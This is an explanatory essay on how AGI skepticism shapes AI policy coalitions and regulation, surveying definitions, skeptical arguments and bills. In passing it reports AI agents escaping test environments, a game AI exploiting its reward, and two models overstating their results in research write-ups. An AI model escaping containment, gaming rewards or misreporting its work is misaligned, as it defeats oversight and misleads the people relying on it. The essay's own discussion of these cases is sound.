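# How AGI skepticism shapes AI safety policy coalitions and regulatory priorities

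## What is AGI skepticism, and who takes part in the policy argument?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no generally agreed definition. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. AGI skepticism is the view that AGI is impossible, far off, incoherent as a concept, or mainly hype. Skeptics include machine-learning researchers, linguists and sociologists, who disagree about much else, including whether governments should regulate AI.

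The dispute matters to governments because they have limited staff, money and legislative time. An official who expects machines to escape human control within a few years has reason to license or halt the most capable models, while one who thinks AGI is a sales pitch has reason to focus instead on the software that already screens job applicants and borrowers. People on both sides have been lobbying the same officials in the European Union and the United States for years.

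The term AGI predates the policy argument about it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

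### Rival definitions, and why they trouble a legislator

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", while its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". These definitions cover different systems. A system that could out-argue any lawyer but had no body might well meet the second definition and fail the first, if economically valuable work includes nursing, plumbing and warehouse jobs. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender describe a third test, used in a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, of whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. They think the definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them.

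*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which AGI must match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that ability into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and scores models on each using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the largest gap in long-term memory storage. Because the standard requires parity in every domain, a model that is superb at mathematics but poor at remembering fails it, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. The same model could qualify under OpenAI's charter, where poor memory matters only if it harms the model's work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects most such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so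 "as general as a human" is not a coherent target.

Competing definitions of AGI cause more trouble for legislators than for researchers, because a statute attaches duties and penalties to the words. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. According to a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The word "match" extends the ban to AGI, which most people distinguish from superintelligence. On the same day, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On Brockman's reading,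 the ban might have covered a product that customers were already using, although one serious gap on the ten-domain test could have kept Astra outside it.

Three weeks later the two lawmakers unveiled the legislation, and the description had changed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the bill's text follows that description, AGI that only matches human ability falls outside the first half of the definition.

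Some drafters avoid the problem by counting computation. Congress Docket's *S. 2938*, a summary of another Senate bill, describes an "advanced" AI system as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company can check that number in advance, but it only loosely measures what the model can do. Vagueness matters less in a law that only orders study, because nobody faces prison over how a term is interpreted. The defence act of December 2025 requires a Pentagon committee to plan for AI that approaches or achieves AGI but never defines the term, as the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) shows.

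Officials also use terms like AGI inconsistently when they speak. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) examines an interview between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. During the interview, the definition of AGI narrowed from something that could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, only better, to "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio objects that the second definition would fit a calculator. President Donald Trump has since adopted "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general.

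### Three questions that people run together

The policy argument involves three separate questions: whether AGI will come soon, whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and whether governments should regulate it. People often assume that answering one answers the others. A system far short of AGI can do serious damage if someone connects it to the wrong network, and a person may expect superintelligence and look forward to it. Someone who sees real danger may still prefer lawsuits to regulation, or doubt that regulators would know what to do.

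Even the first question contains several questions. Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent could hold that view and still expect AGI soon by another method. The survey, published by March 2025, also predates Astra and the other models of 2026.

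The five people below give different combinations of answers.

| Person | Will AGI come soon? | Is advanced AI dangerous? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Doubts that current methods lead there | Yes, though extinction worries him little | Create an AI agency, perhaps impose a temporary pause |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Doubts that current methods lead there | No | Let development continue at full pace |
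| Emily Bender, linguist | Calls AGI a myth | The harm comes from companies and how they use the idea | Hold companies to account |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Expects it | Yes | Back a slower pace and outside evaluation |
| Donald Trump, US president | Welcomes superintelligence | No | Reject international oversight |

Marcus and LeCun both doubt the dominant AI technology but draw opposite conclusions about policy. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) repeats his call for an AI agency, which he first made to the Senate in 2023. He accepts that a years-long pause may prove necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He thinks humanity is too resilient and too widespread to die out easily. He is alarmed instead that the leading companies are already causing harm and have no serious plan for the risks (Marcus, 2026, *The Case for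 Boycotting Generative AI*).

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems. He has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the environments were leaky and badly designed. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development. He added that, with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. His opposition to a slowdown is therefore a narrower position than rejecting every rule.

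Bender agrees with LeCun that much talk of AGI is fantasy, but she and Hanna see the fantasy as a way for companies to escape accountability. They blame it in part for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Amodei and Trump also disagree, though both speak of extraordinarily capable machines. Amodei published an essay in September 2026 asking companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access, while Trump dismissed the existential threat as a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

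So a person's forecast about AGI is a poor guide to that person's politics. Whether they see serious harm from AI is a better guide, since everyone in the table who does wants some check on the companies. The table covers only five people, chosen for contrast, so it can't show how common each combination is. Trump's position is better called risk dismissal, the view that advanced AI poses no serious danger, than skepticism. The forecast still affects which rules a person wants. For example, someone who thinks AGI is a myth has little reason to support a law against building it.

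### The groups in the argument

The AI safety community includes researchers and advocates who worry mainly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Many of them come from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The AI ethics community worries mainly about present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

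Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the AI safety and AI ethics communities are less opposed than press coverage tends to suggest. The deepest difference they find is probably over how likely it is that anyone will build autonomous systems beyond human control. People in ethics generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Values differ too, with safety researchers inclined to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and ethics researchers inclined to put the worst-off first. But both communities doubt that the companies will act responsibly, and they support many of the same policy proposals. The names "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading, because biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies, and what the living owe to future generations is an ethical question.

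People who work on AI ethics are not necessarily AGI skeptics. In this argument, "ethics" refers to a set of concerns, while skepticism is a view about what machines will be able to do. Bender and Hanna have both, but someone who spends a career on discriminatory hiring software may have no opinion about AGI at all. Some prominent skeptics come from the technical mainstream. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. One of his complaints is that making it the dominant topic harms technological development, an objection that an activist against the industry would be unlikely to make.

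The safety community is also divided. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Industry opponents of regulation form a third party. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) calls them accelerationists and uses the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as its example. His 2023 manifesto describes growth as the source of nearly everything good and regulation as an obstacle to it. Another opponent, the investor Joe Lonsdale, wants companies to pay for the damage their systems do, and presents this as a reason to have no regulator. *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false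 dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) agrees that companies should be liable but denies that this makes a regulator unnecessary. Not everyone in industry belongs to this third party, though. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown.

All of them address officials in EU institutions, EU member governments, the White House, Congress, and the American state legislatures. Officials are also advocates themselves, as Sanders and Trump are, and some adopt an argument because it helps them in a dispute they are already in.

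### What would count as influence

A policy coalition is a set of people and organisations that coordinate to press for the same rule, though not necessarily for the same reasons. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, have found common cause against data centres, though they agree on little else. A rule may resemble a coalition's argument without having been influenced by it. Evidence of influence can include the argument's wording in official texts and the reasons officials give, though officials have motives to make their reasons sound better than they were. The argument must also have reached officials before they settled on the rule, and it must explain the rule better than alternatives such as an election, a lobbying campaign or a publicised accident.

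None of these proves much on its own. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critical scholarship on present harms informed the EU's AI Act, but their method is a close reading of three manifestos, which can show what kind of law a text favours but not who acted on it. Quotation is better evidence. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), for a moratorium on new data centres, quotes both the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI training and a later call to prohibit superintelligence, so the drafters clearly knew of both. It is harder to tell whether either changed anyone's mind, since politicians like to quote people who already agree with them. The influence of skeptical arguments is even harder to trace, because their success may mean that a rule was never written.

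In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as systems able to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". In December Congress enacted a committee with the same deadlines and nearly the same members, but dropped AGI from its name and removed the definition. The enacted text still mentions AGI repeatedly among the committee's duties, and it extends those duties to advanced AI in general. That wider scope would have given drafters a reason to change the name whatever they thought of AGI. The timing and wording are also consistent with skeptics having influenced the change, but without testimony from someone who took part, the wider scope explains it at least as well.

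## What are the skeptical arguments, and what policy follows from each?

AGI skeptics have put four main arguments to officials: that nobody can build AGI by training machines on data, that today's methods are the wrong way to build AGI or that it is far off, that AGI is a sales pitch with an ideology behind it, and that even very capable AI will change society slowly. A person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who make the last argument in "AI as Normal Technology", say they are not AI skeptics and compare AI to the industrial revolution. Their work belongs here because it gives officials a reason not to organise policy around superintelligence.

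### The impossibility argument

The boldest skeptical claim is mathematical:

1. To build AGI by machine learning, an engineer must find, from examples of human behaviour, a program that behaves roughly as people do.
2. No method can find such a program in a realistic time once situations become as complicated as those in ordinary life.
3. So nobody will build AGI this way in the foreseeable future.

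To prove the second premise, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real company does. Dr. Ingenia has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The paper also grants that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists and the engineer only has to find it.

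In the formal version, a string of *n* binary digits describes each situation, and the engineer draws samples of situations paired with human behaviours from a distribution called *D*. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, a smaller set *B*<sub>s</sub> counts as human-like in situation *s*. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least

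|*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, a guesser gets 1% right, and the program only has to beat that by the small margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer can fail on most attempts, because the definition requires only a similarly modest probability of success.

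The proof then brings in a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A solver gets samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is a single digit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict *y* from *x* every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow out of all proportion as *n* increases. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast way of building human-like AI would also be a fast way of solving the puzzle:

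1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and treat *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
2. Run Dr. Ingenia's learning method on samples from the puzzle many times.
3. Test each program it produces on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, some runs will produce a program that beats guessing, and if none exists, no run can. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist. The paper concludes that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and calls such systems "decoys".

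*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the first of those steps is flawed. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof *D* is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies, so long as a computer can sample from it in reasonable time. A learning method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzles without contradicting the proof. The proof shows only that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

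Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Every line of the proof applies equally well, yet engineers solved ImageNet more than a decade ago. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Human behaviour has structure, just as photographs do (chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves), and a learner that starts with suitable assumptions, which computer scientists call inductive biases, can exploit it.

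An older result shows that a worst-case proof can have little bearing on practice. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with only two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, a standard mark of intractability. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes, the theorem does not make every practical case hard, and engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

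To repair the proof, someone would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and then need to show that this behaviour includes something unlearnable. People can carry out some procedures whose results are very hard to predict, such as encrypting a message by hand, but they do so with pen and paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. Guerzhoy claims only that this way of proving AGI unlearnable faces serious obstacles, not that AGI is learnable.

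Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to cite chatbots as counterexamples. They answer that AI systems seem human-like only under lenient tests, and that existing systems fail even the low standard in the theorem. The second claim is hard to accept, because sensible answers to an ordinary question make up a tiny fraction of all possible strings of text, and chatbots routinely produce them. The theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer, so no single success refutes it. But they set the bar very low to strengthen their result, which makes the result look less convincing when systems clear it.

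The argument also relies on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was intractable, either the conjecture is false or an exponentially unlikely accident took place. But evolution had a planet and billions of years, so its success is only weak evidence that a company could do the same with the resources it has.

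Van Rooij and colleagues make recommendations mostly for their own discipline. They want cognitive scientists to stop treating AI systems as models of the mind or as stand-ins for human participants in experiments, and to use computation as a tool for theory instead. They also object to companies replacing workers with AI, a practice they say depends on hidden and badly paid labour. They neither propose nor oppose any AI law. If they are right, governments have no reason to prepare for AGI but good reason to test "decoys" before hospitals rely on them, because van Rooij and colleagues expect such systems to make large errors that casual use does not reveal.

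### Mueller's three errors

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, also calls AGI a myth but addresses policymakers. His paper *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* identifies three errors in the idea, which Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises. The first is the belief that machine intelligence can become general without limit. The second is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that a machine with superior computing ability would gain unlimited physical power. A data centre can't maintain itself or fetch its own electricity, and people can switch it off.

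In one of Mueller's examples, an AI playing a boat-racing video game learned that it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He treats this as a fault in the reward, not a sign that the AI has a will, and says programmers can correct such faults.

People who worry about loss of control can accept almost all of this. A system that is very good at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it is bad at much else, so their argument doesn't require limitless generality. They worry that the boat, whether or not it wanted anything, pursued a score instead of the goal its designers meant, and that a more capable system might do the same where nobody notices in time to reprogram it. A system with a bank account and an internet connection can also pay people to act for it in the physical world. Mueller's best point is that each of these steps takes time and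 human cooperation, which gives people chances to intervene. His case is weaker where it depends on what AI can't yet do. Neuroscience News lists complex, autonomous problem-solving among the things beyond AI, but AI systems have since settled open problems in mathematics.

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, concludes that governments should not regulate "AI" as such. He rejects the label altogether, arguing that it covers an ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software with no distinctive governance problems. He would have copyright law deal with the copying of training data and let the Food and Drug Administration and the medical profession oversee AI in medicine. He fears that belief in AGI encourages sweeping, even authoritarian, control over information technology. He was already making this case in May 2024, when the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI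 Write This Paper?* (2024) promoted his research.

Sector rules can be strict. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medical product off the market, a power that few proposed AI agencies would have. But hospitals, banks and law firms may all use the same underlying model. If that model is faulty, their three regulators will each see only part of the problem, and none may have the authority to examine the developer. Whether a government needs an AI-specific law depends on how often this happens, which can be determined without taking a position on AGI.

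### Wrong method, or a distant date

The second argument leaves open whether AGI is possible. Its premises are that today's leading systems grew out of language models, which learn by predicting text, and that general intelligence requires something this kind of training can't supply. Its conclusion is that more data and computing power won't produce AGI. That would take a new discovery, and nobody can predict when it will come.

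Its best-known support is the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. That result depends on what respondents counted as a "current approach". By the spring of 2025, companies were already training models through extensive trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, which some people would call scaling and others a new method. The respondents were also a small fraction of the field. The survey is good evidence that confidence in scaling was far from universal among researchers, but weaker evidence about AGI itself.

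Yann LeCun argues that a machine needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets it predict the results of actions, and that language models have none. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about learning, because large networks can in principle represent a world model and the dispute is over whether they can acquire one from text. He reads Gary Marcus's argument as partly a claim about what such networks can represent at all. He also interprets Bender and colleagues' 2021 comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" as a claim about representation, one that likens the models to much older programs that looked only at the last few words. Such programs cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers.

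Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments are claims about learnability once he restates them precisely. This makes them easier to test, because a claim that a model can't learn something from a feasible amount of data is undermined as soon as a model does.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The adapted set-up makes the perfect score less impressive, but a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months is still very large.

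Mathematics is a still harder test, because the answer to an open problem can't already be in the training data. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three over a sign error. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. A program that only stitched together familiar phrases could not have produced these results.

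AI did worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated what they had done in their write-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

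The record counts against the claim that machines of this kind could not reason about new problems. It is more consistent with the narrower claim that text prediction alone would not be enough, since the systems of 2026 also learn by trial and error and use tools. Marcus has long argued for joining neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning, and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture went through Lean, a proof checker that works by symbolic logic. But if ordinary engineering can supply the missing parts this quickly, the current method's limits give little reason to think AGI is a long way off. A legislator in 2026 should give the forecast that AGI is distant much less weight than it deserved in March 2025.

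Even a correct forecast would not settle most policy questions, as the opposite conclusions of LeCun and Marcus show. Salvaggio takes the survey as a reason to question research priorities, and would rather see effort go to crises in public health, climate and democracy than to chatbots and synthetic images. Skeptics seldom mention that their argument also matters for laws with compute thresholds, which impose duties above a set amount of training computation. If AGI comes from a new method that needs less computation, as LeCun's position allows, such laws could miss it.

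### Hype and ideology

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that "AGI" refers to no definite technology, that companies and investors profit from belief in it, and that this belief excuses them from obligations they would otherwise have. On this view, officials should stop making policy around AGI.

Hanna and Bender argue that the term "AGI" suggests that a program good at predicting words can also run social services or do science alone. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who has suggested using AI on traffic and homelessness, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Sam Altman proposes "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of a powerful AI system's output, where others might propose wages or public services. Hanna and Bender see these promises as a cover for abandoning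 the existing social contract. Promises of AGI also helped to motivate Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced beside President Trump in January 2025. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes today's chatbots as "brilliant marketing" for AGI, since companies can present them as proof that larger advances are coming soon.

A related argument concerns the origins of the goal of building AGI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which Hanna and Bender recommend, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These variously hope to enhance human beings, spread into space or secure a vast future population. Gebru and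 Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI, and that this movement uses the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability.

When a claim about AGI is useful to a company, that is a reason to discount the company's testimony, not the claim itself. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, listeners learn nothing from the announcement and should rely on other evidence. The company's motive isn't evidence that AGI is far away, and it doesn't weaken the evidence from benchmark results and machine-checked proofs. The same suspicion applies to people who play down fears about AI, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips on which AI runs.

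An idea's origins are a poor guide to its truth. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but correlation coefficients still work. The TESCREAL label also groups together people who disagree on the point that matters most for policy. Hanna and Bender mention both Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. A lawmaker could not infer from the two men's shared belief in superintelligence whether they would want subsidies or a ban. History and ideology are more relevant to the question of why a few companies should choose this goal for everyone.

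Gebru and Torres's best argument does not depend on the intellectual ancestry of AGI. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a stated purpose, because the purpose defines what counts as failure, but nobody can properly test a system meant to do any task. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which safety protocols are possible. If that advice became law, developers of general-purpose models would have to state and test each use before sale, a heavier burden than most current rules impose. Evaluators can still test a general model for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, which is the usual reply to this argument. However, those tests cover only known dangers, not the ones nobody has thought of.

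These arguments therefore support more accountability, through scrutiny of public money spent on promises of AGI and no exemption from state law for companies that invoke AGI. The claim that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms is separate and needs evidence about attention and money.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published an essay that has become the main alternative to both AGI enthusiasm and AGI alarm, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" does not mean minor, since electricity is normal in their sense. Their argument runs:

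1. AI changes society when people put it to use, and a laboratory breakthrough alone changes little.
2. People and organisations take up new technology slowly, above all where mistakes are costly.
3. So the largest effects will take decades, and people can remain in control throughout.

They divide progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or an organisation decides to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model might learn to design promising drugs in a week, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years.

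*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. It also points out that people have been bad at predicting AI's social effects. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made "eerily accurate" predictions about the technology but mostly wrong ones about its effects on society. Few people foresaw AI companions or the delusions that some chatbots encourage, and the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections did not happen.

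This unpredictability gives officials a reason to prepare for many outcomes instead of relying on one forecast. *AI as Normal Technology* calls this approach resilience, defined as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club, 2025). It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful models. It also recommends that governments fund research that reduces uncertainty, because estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can't draw on anything like the accident records insurers use to calculate premiums.

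The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that jobs and output looked about as one would expect from a normal technology, but he called AI abnormal in its risks because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee. He concluded that extraordinary government action might be justified. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since attackers can use AI before institutions such as hospitals have retrained their staff. The case for resilience depends instead on the premise that defenders can keep up with attackers if governments help them.

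They support that premise with the history of computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and distributed fixes faster. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found flaws at a scale no human can match, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers. Their proposal for biological weapons is to put barriers at later steps in making them, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI.

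They argue that nonproliferation has to become harsher over time. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government would have to license models and restrict the publication of their weights to keep the ability scarce. They don't oppose every restriction, and consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that can give defenders time. They also describe chip export controls as modest, and count transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who think AI is abnormal.

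The dispute is therefore narrower than the two labels suggest. If restrictions give defenders six months, they can use the time to repair power grids and hospital systems. The main disagreement is over whether they would. The paper acknowledges that the US government is bad at the slow, shared work that resilience needs, and warns that this weakness makes emergency powers tempting. A critic can answer that the same weakness counts against resilience, because a plan that depends on a competent government is a poor defence against a danger that might arrive before one exists.

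### How the normal technology view has moved

The original essay rejected "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capability. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor still held that their reasoning would apply even if AI could improve itself, a possibility they called hypothetical. The wording had changed by July 2026, when Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He took the possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it", because he thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

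In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan founded a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced fast. They also criticise people who would protect existing institutions from all disruption, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their policy still centres on resilience.

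This concession is real but limited. They still expect institutions to set the pace, but they now name an event that could end the framework's usefulness and are trying to detect it early. They have good reason to look at AI research first. A laboratory that invents a tool can start using it the same day, without a clinical trial or a new law, so the limits that slow adoption in medicine barely apply there. Narayanan told the conference that the problem of adapting had reached software engineering and AI research before law or journalism.

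Some critics think the label "normal technology" is no longer useful. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this is the wrong test. AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and "normal" would then be an odd word for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such complaints that they mean a causal framework, which they admit many readers find almost tautological. Almost everyone can agree that technology affects society only through use, but that claim is too weak to show that a government should prefer resilience to nonproliferation. That preference depends on how quickly rivals catch up and how well defenders respond, and both could change.

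### From argument to policy

None of these arguments supports a general opposition to regulation without an added premise. If AGI is impossible, for example, there is no case for a law about AGI, but that is no reason to exempt a company whose existing software wrongly rejects loan applicants. Mueller comes closest to a general case for fewer AI laws, but even he relies on other laws in their place. The arguments are still relevant to choosing between measures, and they give officials reasons to resist rules that make sense only if superintelligence is near.

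| Argument | What its proponents want | What someone must add to reach "regulate less" |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human-like behaviour is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | An end to claims that AGI is inevitable, and AI as a tool for theory in cognitive science | Only AGI could do enough harm to need rules |
| AGI is a myth built on three errors (Mueller) | Rules for each sector in place of one AI law | Existing laws already cover the harms, and regulators enforce them |
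| Current methods won't reach AGI (LeCun, Marcus) | LeCun: no slowdown. Marcus: an AI agency | Systems built with current methods are safe enough |
| AGI is hype with an ideology behind it (Hanna and Bender, Gebru and Torres) | Accountability for companies, and systems with defined, testable tasks | Companies that exaggerate their products need less supervision |
| AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Public investment in resilience, and research to reduce uncertainty | Society will build its defences without laws or public money |

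## Why did skeptics and people worried about advanced AI become rival camps?

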